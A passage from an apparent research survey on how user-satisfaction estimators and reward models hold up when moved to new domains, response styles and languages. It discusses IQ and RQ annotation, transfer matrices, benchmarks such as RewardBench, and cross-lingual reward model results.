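Adding 30 calls from the service helped on hospitality, where the correlation rose at each step. On device support, the correlation rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, which could be noise, and UAR fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The adapted estimator more often gave a 3 or a 4 to the few turns that annotators had rated 1 or 2. It became better at ordering ordinary turns but missed more of the failures, which a company would presumably most want to find.

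The unadapted bus estimator's errors on device support follow a clear pattern. Each row below shows how it scored the turns that annotators gave a particular rating.

| Annotators' rating | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 | Predicted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 80 | 64 | 95 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 65 | 38 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

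The estimator underrated good turns. It predicted a 3 for 65 of the 117 turns that annotators rated 4, and for a third of the turns they rated 5. Its predictions of 5 were right 94% of the time, but its predictions of 3 were right only 14% of the time. Across all turns, the mean prediction was 3.7 and the mean annotator rating was 4.4. A manager looking at the predictions would conclude that half of all turns deserved a 3 or less, but annotators rated only 14% of turns that low.

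A change in the base rate probably explains much of this. Bus calls had an average IQ of 3.5, while the two commercial services averaged 4.3 and 4.4. An estimator trained on bus calls learns that middling ratings are common, so it will predict them too often when the evidence is unclear. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so the estimator could keep 94% of its rank correlation and still be 0.7 points too low on average.

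On device support, the estimator's mistakes were at least in the safer direction, since it never gave a 4 or a 5 to a turn rated 1 or 2. On hospitality, it gave one of these high scores to 6 of the 15 worst turns. Fifteen turns are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and Stoyanchev and colleagues say that testing the estimator on low-rated turns will require more of them.

### When the label does not transfer

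People use Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for several things in one sitting. A user might play music, cancel an appointment if it is going to rain, and then look for a film. This makes IQ hard to annotate, because annotators must judge the conversation so far. They have to decide whether a failed calendar request should count against a conversation that began well with music, or whether the request starts a new interaction.

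*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, a paper from Amazon, proposed a simpler scheme called Response Quality (RQ). Annotators rate each system response separately, but they can read the whole conversation, including what the user says next. To compare the schemes, the researchers asked eight people to pursue 30 goals across eight Alexa domains. Three annotators then rated 700 turns for IQ, and another three rated 950 turns for RQ.

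The RQ annotators' ratings correlated 0.94 with each other, compared with 0.20 for IQ. On calls about a single subject, IQ annotators' ratings had correlated 0.66 to 0.72. The IQ correlation probably fell because annotators couldn't agree on where one interaction ended and the next began (kappa of only 0.16). The comparison between RQ and IQ isn't perfectly controlled, since the two schemes covered different goals and turns, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

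Here the label itself had failed to transfer, before anyone trained a model on it. If annotators barely agree with each other, an estimator that reproduces one annotator's ratings will not match another's, and collecting more ratings under the same scheme helps little. Two or three people can check for this by rating a few dozen conversations from the target context and comparing their ratings before anyone spends money on adapting the estimator.

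### A new Alexa domain

The researchers used the RQ scheme to label 30,500 turns from 26 Alexa domains and trained several models. They set aside 200 turns from an application that was not in the training data. The best model's predictions correlated 0.79 with the annotators' ratings on multi-turn conversations in familiar domains, and 0.67 on the new application. Its F-score for detecting dissatisfied turns, which combines the share of those turns it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.78 on the familiar domains and 0.79 on the new application.

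Both comparisons are weak because they use the same model on different test data. The new application may be harder to rate, in which case a model trained on it would also score below 0.79. F-scores also rise with the share of dissatisfied turns. Flagging every turn gives an F-score of 0.46 if 30% of turns are dissatisfied and 0.67 if half are. Amazon kept the exact shares confidential, so it is hard to tell whether the model detected dissatisfied turns as well in the new application as it did before.

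The most informative test removed inputs one at a time. Removing the input that records whether the system's reply contains an apology or a refusal, such as "sorry, I don't know that one", lowered the correlation only from 0.79 to 0.78 on familiar multi-turn domains, but from 0.67 to 0.50 on the new application. The model had presumably learned other signs of failure on the familiar domains and could use them to make up for the missing input. A developer who chose inputs using only data from familiar domains could easily have dropped the one that mattered most for transfer.

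Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, point out that this input relies on particular phrases, so it would not work on a system whose failure messages are worded differently. They replaced most of the hand-made inputs with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to represent a sentence's meaning.

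They tested the new model on 450 conversations about film recommendations and bookings, and varied how many of these were in the training data. The correlation was 0.55 with none, 0.67 with 10% (45 conversations), and 0.78 with 90%. This is a better measure of how much an unfamiliar domain lowers the correlation, because the test domain is the same throughout. The correlation was about 0.23 lower with none of the conversations than with 90% of them, and adding 45 recovered about half of that loss.

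Detecting dissatisfied turns took less data than judging how dissatisfied people were. With 45 target conversations, the F-score reached 0.75, which was not significantly different from the model's overall level of 0.78. The correlation needed 60% of the target conversations to come this close to its overall level. Unlike in the earlier study, detection in this domain was clearly worse without target data, with an F-score of 0.68.

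### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers usually measure transfer between domains by training a model on each one and testing it on all of them. Sun and colleagues did this with the four English parts of the USS dataset. Two of these, SGD and MultiWOZ, contain conversations with assistants that handle bookings and similar tasks. ReDial contains film recommendations, and CCPE contains conversations about people's taste in films. The table shows the UAR of BERT, an early pretrained language model.

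| Trained on | Tested on SGD | Tested on MultiWOZ | Tested on ReDial | Tested on CCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.254 | 0.223 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| ReDial | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| CCPE | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.232 |

The fair way to read this is down a column, because every number in a column comes from the same test domain. On SGD, the model trained there scored 0.261, and the one trained on MultiWOZ scored 0.233. That looks like a loss of 11%, which would be excellent transfer. But guessing gives 0.20, so the proper question is how much of the advantage over guessing is left:

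$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{transfer score} - \text{chance}}{\text{in-domain score} - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.233 - 0.20}{0.261 - 0.20} \approx 0.54$$

The MultiWOZ model's absolute drop is small mainly because the model was weak to begin with, and it still lost nearly half of its very small advantage. BERT had the highest average over the twelve transfer tests, at 0.228, followed by a recurrent network at 0.222 and a simpler classifier at 0.210. Sun and colleagues conclude that BERT generalises better across domains than the alternatives they tried, but all three averages are so close to 0.20 that the order matters little in practice.

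The in-domain score is a rough upper limit on the transfer score, and it needs as much scrutiny. When it is too low, as on the customer-service calls, transfer looks better than it is. BERT's F-score for dissatisfied turns in SGD was only 0.048, even when it was trained on SGD. About 5.6% of SGD turns are dissatisfied, so flagging every turn would give an F-score of about 0.11.

Part of the problem is the task itself. The USS annotators judged satisfaction before reading the user's next message, and the models don't see that message either. The Alexa models did use it, and a rephrased request is a strong hint that the last answer was bad.

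A ceiling can also be too high, as Ultes found in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, which used the LEGO bus calls. Each turn's label describes the call so far, so one call yields many overlapping examples. Earlier studies had split these examples at random, which put pieces of the same call in both the training and the test data. Ultes's recurrent network reached a UAR of 0.78 with a random split, but a similar network reached only 0.54 when each call was kept whole. Anyone who used 0.78 as the ceiling would blame the new domain for a loss that was due to memorised calls.

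When a rating is rare, a few turns can decide the result. Only 5 of the 13,833 turns in SGD have a rating of 1, but together they make up a fifth of the UAR score. If the test covers the whole dataset, classifying one more of them correctly raises the score by 0.04, which is more than the gap of 0.028 between 0.261 and 0.233. CCPE has only four turns with a rating of 5, which may be why a model trained on ReDial appears to score higher on CCPE than the model trained on CCPE itself, 0.239 to 0.232. Another possible reason is that both datasets are about films, but a difference of 0.007 is too small to show which explanation is right.

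A transfer result therefore means little without the score for guessing, the score of a good model trained on the target domain, and the number of test examples for each rating. Reporting more than one measure also helps. On hospitality calls, the bus estimator kept 65% of the in-domain advantage by rank correlation and 80% by UAR. The 65% is more relevant to a company that wants to rank calls by quality.

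### Using the estimator as a reward in other domains

Developers can also use estimators to train a dialogue policy, the part of a spoken dialogue system that decides what to do next, such as asking for a price range or confirming an answer. They often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. In *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (2021), Ultes and Maier argue that an estimator trained on one domain can supply this reward in many others with a similar task. The detailed results are in two earlier papers.

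Ultes and colleagues took the estimator trained on bus calls and used it to train policies for restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, and for laptop shopping. If a conversation lasts $T$ turns and the estimator gives it a final IQ of $q$, the reward is

$$R = -T + 5(q - 1)$$

A six-turn conversation earns 14 points with an IQ of 5 and 4 points with an IQ of 3. The usual reward, used for comparison, also subtracts a point per turn, but adds 20 if the task succeeds and nothing if it fails. The bus estimator has no access to the user's goal, so the policy had to learn to complete tasks without feedback on whether it had completed them.

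In simulation this worked surprisingly well. Ultes later repeated the experiment with a recurrent network as the estimator. Averaged over the five domains, policies trained on estimated IQ and on task success both completed 98% of tasks. When the simulation garbled 30% of what the user meant, they completed 82% and 83%, respectively. The 2017 results were less even. For Cambridge hotels with 15% garbling, task success was 66% with the IQ reward and 79% with the usual one.

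The simulated users are programs that receive a goal and answer the system's questions until they reach it. They are a reasonable test of task success, because the program can check the system's answer against its goal, but they can't test satisfaction because they don't feel any. In these studies, the satisfaction scores for each policy trained on an estimator come from the same estimator used to train it. The average estimated IQ rose from 3.31 with the task-success reward to 3.48 with the recurrent network's reward, but training a policy to raise a score will usually raise it, whether or not people would notice any improvement.

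Ultes and colleagues ran one test with real people, recruited online to phone the Cambridge restaurant system. Policies trained on estimated IQ succeeded as often as those trained on task success, and callers rated them slightly higher. There were only two policies for each reward, so the small difference in ratings is weak evidence. The equal success rate is stronger support for the method, but it comes from a single domain that closely resembles bus enquiries. In both, the caller states a few constraints and the system looks up a match.

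The success seems to depend on inputs that mean the same thing in both domains. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) trained an estimator on the same kind of bus calls but gave it the words of the conversation instead of the recogniser's statistics. On bus calls it was slightly more accurate than Ultes's network, with a UAR of 0.55 against 0.54 and a kappa of 0.74 against 0.65. Using it as the reward instead of task success also raised simulated success on the harder version of the bus task from 81% to 97%.

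In the Cambridge restaurant domain, policies trained with the word-based estimator completed 44% of tasks, compared with 99% for the task-success reward. Ultes had also reached 99% there with the estimator that ignores words. Rojas-Barahona calls the experiment preliminary, and results varied between runs with a spread of about 26 points, but even the better runs were probably far below 99%. A developer who compared the two estimators only on bus calls would have chosen the word-based one.

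## Reward models facing unfamiliar prompts and responses

In the restaurant experiments, an estimator that used the words of a conversation transferred much worse than one that used only statistics about the conversation. Reward models take only text as input, and that text can become unfamiliar because new users ask about new things or because a new AI model answers the same questions differently.

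If a company tests a reward model on new prompts and new responses together, it cannot tell which of them reduced the model's accuracy. The distinction matters because opening a chatbot to new customers mostly changes the prompts, while replacing its language model changes only the responses.

Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses would also be expected to have different effects for a mathematical reason. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any offset their scores share, so an unfamiliar prompt does harm only when it shifts the two scores by different amounts. An unfamiliar response can easily cause such a difference because it can shift one score without shifting the other.

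### Translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They tested one public reward model, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with a few hundred million parameters. The test dataset records which of two summaries people preferred, so the prompt is the text to summarise and the responses are the two summaries. To make inputs unfamiliar, the researchers machine-translated them into French, Spanish and German separately, then averaged the results across the three languages.

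| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Guessing gives 50%, so these drops removed about 9% and 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The language made little difference. With translated summaries, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

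The calibration figures are more worrying. If the model's miscalibration is all overconfidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 87% for English inputs and 86% for translated summaries. Confidence therefore fell by one point on translated summaries, while accuracy fell by nearly seven. On translated prompts, confidence fell to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, so the model became less overconfident than it was in English.

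Low sensitivity to prompts may be a weakness. Even replacing the prompts with random words reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. Checking a summary for errors requires the original text, so the model was probably scoring the summaries largely on qualities visible in the summaries themselves, such as fluency.

Newer reward models seem to have a milder form of this weakness. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses in different styles for each prompt, then created new prompts that each suited only one of the four. A reward model can't do well on this test by ranking responses on general quality, because the right answer depends on the prompt. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

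### Overconfidence near the edge of the training data

Translation produces a shift of only one size, so LeVine and colleagues scrambled the English text to produce shifts of different sizes. Each word had a set probability of being deleted, replaced by a random English word or followed by one. At 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship can be fixed gains words like "juryman" and "trombidiid" but is still readable, while at 75% it is close to gibberish.

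Scrambling the summaries slightly reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With heavier scrambling, confidence fell quickly to match accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the most scrambled summaries than on normal ones. Scrambling the prompts, however heavily, had little effect on calibration.

Good calibration on gibberish makes the worst inputs easy to catch, although it doesn't make the model any better at choosing between summaries. A company that sends low-confidence comparisons to human reviewers would catch the gibberish but miss many errors on text that is only slightly odd. Text from a new AI model is more likely to be slightly odd than gibberish. The translated summaries also fell in this range, with results similar to those for about 15% scrambling. LeVine and colleagues suspect that DeBERTa had learned enough of other languages in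 pretraining for translations to be only mildly unfamiliar.

Bradley–Terry confidence does not necessarily fall on unfamiliar text. A score gap of 1.9 gives 87% confidence. If a model is right 66% of the time, the typical gap would have to shrink to about 0.65 for its confidence to match its accuracy, but a few odd words can reorder the scores without bringing them closer together. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace poor generalisation to a related problem. They find that Bradley–Terry training makes the sizes of a model's internal representations vary too much, and they propose a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. The penalty limits extreme scores, which also produce extreme confidence.

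There is some evidence that newer reward models are overconfident, although it concerns correctness rather than satisfaction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. The estimates were consistently too high, especially when a weaker AI model was solving the problem. These reward models do not account for which AI model will finish the solution, so an estimate that suits a strong one is too high for a weak one.

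The 2023 study provides limited support for general claims because it covers one small reward model and one task. Machine translation may also have blurred the differences between summaries, so some of the lost accuracy may not be due to the reward model. This problem is worse for scrambling, and LeVine and colleagues note that people's original choices may no longer hold once the text is heavily scrambled. They also do not claim that scrambled text represents any real shift. The finding about slight scrambling is more reliable, since most of each summary survives. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), attributes the 65.7% accuracy to random word changes, but that figure comes from the translation experiment. A change of subject matter can also be fairly harmless. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that reward models trained on summaries of Reddit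 posts agreed reasonably well with people about summaries of news articles.

### The same answer in different words

Newer and larger reward models are more accurate on familiar data, but they still lose accuracy when the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, to a standard set of response pairs. None of these changes should alter which response is better. The paper tested ten leading reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped for models of every size and type, sometimes to below 50%. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate model on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

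Some of these changes are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, so failures on it are weak evidence about ordinary use. Paraphrases are closer to what happens when a new AI model gives the same answer in different words. Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model, based on Llama 3, and paraphrasing alone lowered its score by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the category. LeVine's much smaller model lost a similar amount, 7.9 points, when both the prompts and the summaries were translated.

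The researchers then trained a second version with a penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The table shows the accuracy of both versions, averaged over all the changes.

| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
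| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped on changed text in three of the four categories, even though most of the changes were not paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original text in every category. A developer who compared the two versions only on the original text would therefore choose the standard one each time, even though it usually does worse on changed text.

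The way a reward model computes its score affects how much it depends on particular words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two methods:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An explicit reward model multiplies $h(x,y)$, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, by a learned list of weights $u$. An implicit reward model, such as one produced by direct preference optimization, uses the probability that the language model $\pi$ gives to the response, relative to its probability under an earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward.

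Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. The training prompts contained many different statements, but there were only four agreeing and four disagreeing responses. Both types of model ranked every pair correctly when the statements were new and the responses were the original eight. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

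An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking. Training raises the probability of the exact words in a preferred response. Because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one, the alternatives become less likely, including the words of a paraphrase with the same meaning. Similarly, lowering the probability of the words in a rejected response can make their alternatives more likely.

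The effect was less extreme in ordinary chat data, where explicit models also lost accuracy on paraphrased and translated responses but were more robust than implicit models. When the subject changed from chat to maths or code, implicit models did as well or better. This may help explain why *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes maths and code, found that models trained with direct preference optimization were more accurate than explicit ones.

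Reward models that write out their judgment as text may generalise better than those that output only a score. *GRAM* (2025) trained both types on one collection of preferences and tested them on another, and the text-writing models generalised better. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the three text-writing models dropped about as much as the other seven.

### Style as a shortcut

A new AI model may also format its answers differently or write longer ones. *RM-Bench* tests how such differences affect reward models by pairing correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in hard pairs. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat guessing on the hard pairs.

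*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for several versions of one 3-billion-parameter reward model, all trained on prompts from the same dataset.

| Training data and method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New responses from several AI models, with GPT-4o choosing the better one | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| The dataset's own responses and preference labels | 81.7% | 64.5% | 43.2% |
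| New responses, with GPT-4o correcting the worse one and scoring both | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |

All three versions look about equally good on normal pairs. On hard pairs they differ by up to 30 points, and the version in the top row picks the wrong answer 86% of the time. This version would look excellent in a product whose best answers are also the most elaborate. If the company then switched to an AI model that gives short, correct answers, it would score the old model's long, incorrect answers higher.

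The method in the bottom row targets this shortcut. GPT-4o makes the smallest edits that turn a rejected response into a good one, so the two versions differ mainly in quality. Zhou and colleagues also changed the training objective, so the edits may not account for the whole improvement. The result, 32.2%, is still well below what guessing would achieve.

### New tasks and new policies

Training a reward model on one task can improve it on another if both require similar judgment. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) took a language model that could already judge responses and trained it further on preferences about maths. Its accuracy on code rose from 86.8% to 91.6%. Adding code preferences raised this to 93.4%, so maths alone provided nearly three quarters of the gain. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Judging maths and code both involve checking steps for errors,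 which is presumably less useful for deciding whether a model should refuse a request.

Among the tasks Su and colleagues tested, ordinary chat is one of the closest to user satisfaction, and accuracy on it barely changed. The original model was right on 59.4% of chat pairs. After training on maths, code and safety together, it scored 58.1% with the usual method and 61.0% with their proposed method.

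*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), a study of AI agents, separates new tasks from new policies, meaning new AI models doing the work. It presents a model that predicts whether an agent completed its task, based on the agent's actions and the results it got back. Task completion differs from satisfaction, since users can be unhappy with an agent that succeeds. The study is still relevant because a satisfaction predictor for agents would also take a record of the agent's actions as input.

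For each new task, the model needs four attempts labelled as successes and four labelled as failures. It turns each attempt into a list of numbers, averages the successes into one point and the failures into another, and classifies a new attempt by which point is closer. Training moves successes and failures further apart. Even a version with random weights does fairly well, because it receives the same examples and starts from text embeddings in which similar attempts are already close together.

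Gill and colleagues recorded three AI models attempting tasks from three benchmarks. When they trained the predictor on one model's attempts and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795. Training on two models and testing on the third raised it to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 the predictor reached on models whose attempts were in its training data. An untrained version averages about 0.77 across the benchmarks, so training on a single model helped little with the others. The researchers credit the improvement to the variety of models, because the second model attempted the same tasks as the first. However, the second model also added more training attempts, which may account for part of the gain.

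Unseen benchmarks gave very different results, shown here as AUROC.

| Trained on | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.923 | 0.745 | 0.619 |
| Function calling | 0.763 | 0.879 | 0.617 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.796 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| No training | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The trained model did worse than the untrained one on every unseen benchmark. Training on two benchmarks and testing on the third gave the same result. Gill and colleagues argue that this happens because training on other domains overwrites useful structure in the embeddings, which random weights leave mostly intact. Without the untrained model for comparison, an AUROC of 0.796 on customer service would have looked like successful transfer. However, combining domains did little harm, since the model trained on all three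 benchmarks was nearly as good on each as the model trained on that benchmark alone.

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 study, in which unfamiliar responses harmed the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. But translating a prompt leaves the task unchanged, while a new benchmark brings new instructions and tools, which also change the agent's actions. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a reward model will perform well on new prompts that involve a different kind of work.

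### What a benchmark score says about use elsewhere

Few companies can run experiments like these, so many choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the most widely used benchmark, which includes queries meant to be unlike the training data. The best models soon scored above 95%, partly because correct and incorrect maths solutions were formatted differently. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%.

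Overlap between test prompts and training data can also inflate a reward model's score. RewardBench took many of its prompts from existing tests, which developers may have used for training or tuning. For its successor, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts from previously unreleased questions by real chatbot users, and checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

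The new benchmark is also harder in other ways, so that drop doesn't measure only failure on fresh prompts. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, whereas in most of RewardBench 2 it picks the one correct response out of four. A model that is right on 95% of pairs would rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 86% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.95^3$). The format could therefore account for nearly half of a 20-point drop. The two benchmarks agreed less about publicly available reward models than about those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which is a better sign of overfitting. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned the public models to the older benchmark.

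There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model selects responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from one language model, on seven tests that included maths, code and factual questions. The average quality of the chosen responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. *RM-Bench* also reports a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of AI models trained using the reward models.

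The evidence is much weaker when developers use the reward model to train an AI model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good AI models. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor AI models. These reward models had been built on a different language model from the one being trained, or had learned from a different mix of prompts.

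The correlation can be 0.87 across 113 models of widely varying quality and still be negative among the best few, so a benchmark can reliably separate bad reward models from good ones without being able to rank the good ones. Training also pushes an AI model towards responses that the reward model overrates, much more than selecting from 16 ordinary responses does.

Most of the tests in these comparisons check for correct answers, so even a strong correlation would not establish that a reward model predicts satisfaction. A company could use a benchmark to rule out weak candidates, then compare how well the rest predict its users' choices between responses from its own system. For training, Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own language model and data instead of using the finished reward model.

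## Moving a predictor to another language

Most reward models learn from preferences about English text, yet many can also rank responses in Spanish or Korean. Developers usually build them on language models pretrained on many languages, which tend to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. A scoring layer fitted to English can therefore also work in other languages.

The scoring layer is the list of weights $u$ from the previous section, which turns the internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response into a score. Suppose that translating a prompt and its two responses from English into Spanish changes the two representations by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The gap between the two scores is then

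$$u \cdot (h_1 - h_2) + u \cdot (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$$

The first term is the gap in English. If translation changes both representations in the same way, the second term is zero, and the ranking stays the same as in English even if every Spanish score is too low. The ranking can fail if the model represents one response less accurately than the other, or if the two responses are in different languages.

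Training usually adjusts the whole language model as well as the scoring layer, which could damage the model's ability to handle other languages. Training on English seems to do the least damage. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, gave reward models the same passages in five languages and measured how far the five representations of each passage had collapsed into a single direction. Those trained on English preferences stayed closest to the original language model, and those trained on Korean translations of the same preferences collapsed the most. The researchers argue that this is why English training transfers well, but they compared only two small language models, so there could be other reasons.

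### Good transfer and persistent gaps

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained in one language could improve an AI model's responses in another. The experiments covered summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. The reward model either picked the best of several responses or supplied the reward for further training, and judges compared the results with the AI model's ordinary responses. In the best case, human judges preferred the new responses more than 70% of the time. An LLM judge preferred the summaries picked by the reward model 58.8% of the time (50% would mean no improvement), averaged over all 30 pairings of different languages.

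Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 86,000 English preferences and on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then tested the models on translated copies of RewardBench. The English-trained models scored higher in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. This is evidence that English preferences are better training data than their machine translations, but it does not show that they are better than preferences collected from Spanish or Chinese speakers.

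The averages also don't show a drop in accuracy on Chinese chat. English training raised accuracy on Chinese reasoning questions by 17 to 27 points but lowered it on ordinary chat by 11 to 14. One of the two English-trained models was right on only 54.7% of the chat pairs, barely better than guessing. A company choosing a reward model for a Chinese chatbot by average score could easily pick the wrong one.

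Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results in *M-RewardBench*. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages and compared each predictor's accuracy in those languages with its accuracy in English. LLM judges lost about 3 points on average, while reward models that output only a score lost more than 8, as did implicit reward models. The worst of these lost more than 13. Accuracy on chat again fell sharply, by about 20 points for two of the ten best models, although GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.6. The ten models lost an average of only 2.3 points on reasoning, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in every language.

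These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared using a reward model from another language with having none, while Hong and colleagues compared English training data with translated data. Their results could both hold even if a reward model were less accurate in Spanish than in English. Hong and colleagues found large gaps too when they tested four existing models in both English and other languages.

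| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 89.4% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7% | 80.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B (judge) | 90.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 75.6% | 74.1% |

ArmoRM keeps only about half of its advantage over guessing when it is moved from English to Chinese, although Hong and colleagues call the results overall strong transfer because most of the scores are above 70%.

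The choice of metric also matters. A reward model can raise a win rate above 50% even if it is right only slightly more often than chance. In Wu and colleagues' study, the reward models' accuracy was only modestly above simple baselines, and the dialogue models sometimes did worse than a rule based on length alone. Accuracy in a target language also barely predicted which reward model would produce the best responses there (Kendall's tau of 0.1). However, people agreed on only 63% of English summaries and 67% of Spanish ones, so the models' accuracy probably could not have been much higher.

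Some of the measured gap is also due to the translations. Gureja and colleagues found that switching to a better translation system raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on their Chinese translation of RewardBench and 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' Chinese translation, though differences in prompting or in the version of GPT-4o could account for part of the difference between those scores.

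### Newer models

More recent predictors are more accurate. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained only on English preferences, averages 88.2% across the 23 languages. The best score-only reward model in the 2024 study, which was about the same size, averaged 76.2%. An LLM judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reaches 90.8%, compared with 83.5% for the best judge in 2024.

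Without English scores for the new models, we can't tell how much of the gap has closed, but the scores for individual languages give a rough indication. The Skywork model averages 90.7% on German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and about 87.3% on the other 17 languages. The Qwen judge averages 91.3% and 90.6% on the same two groups. So the reward model still seems to lose a few points outside the western European languages, while the judge loses less than one.

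Zhang and colleagues used the Skywork model to choose training data in seven European languages. They argue that this requires only correct rankings within each language, not scores that are comparable across languages. Average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6. This similarity is reassuring, but it does not establish that equal scores reflect equal satisfaction.

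### Languages that are rare in pretraining

A reward model can only transfer to languages that its underlying language model has learned. In the *M-RewardBench* results, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 64.0% in Hebrew and 72.9% in Hindi, while one built on Qwen 2 scored 70.3% in Hebrew and 60.9% in Hindi. The results probably differ because the two language models had learned different languages well. If one language were harder to judge, both reward models should have scored lower in it.

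Tokenisation may be part of the problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Text in a script that is rare in the training data often breaks into many short tokens, and the model may have learned little about them. Hong and colleagues found indirect evidence for this by comparing the sizes of the vectors that represent tokens from different languages. The sizes had similar distributions across languages in two multilingual models, but the distributions for Korean and Chinese tokens differed from those for English tokens in two models trained mainly on English. They did not test whether changing the tokenisation would make a reward model more accurate.

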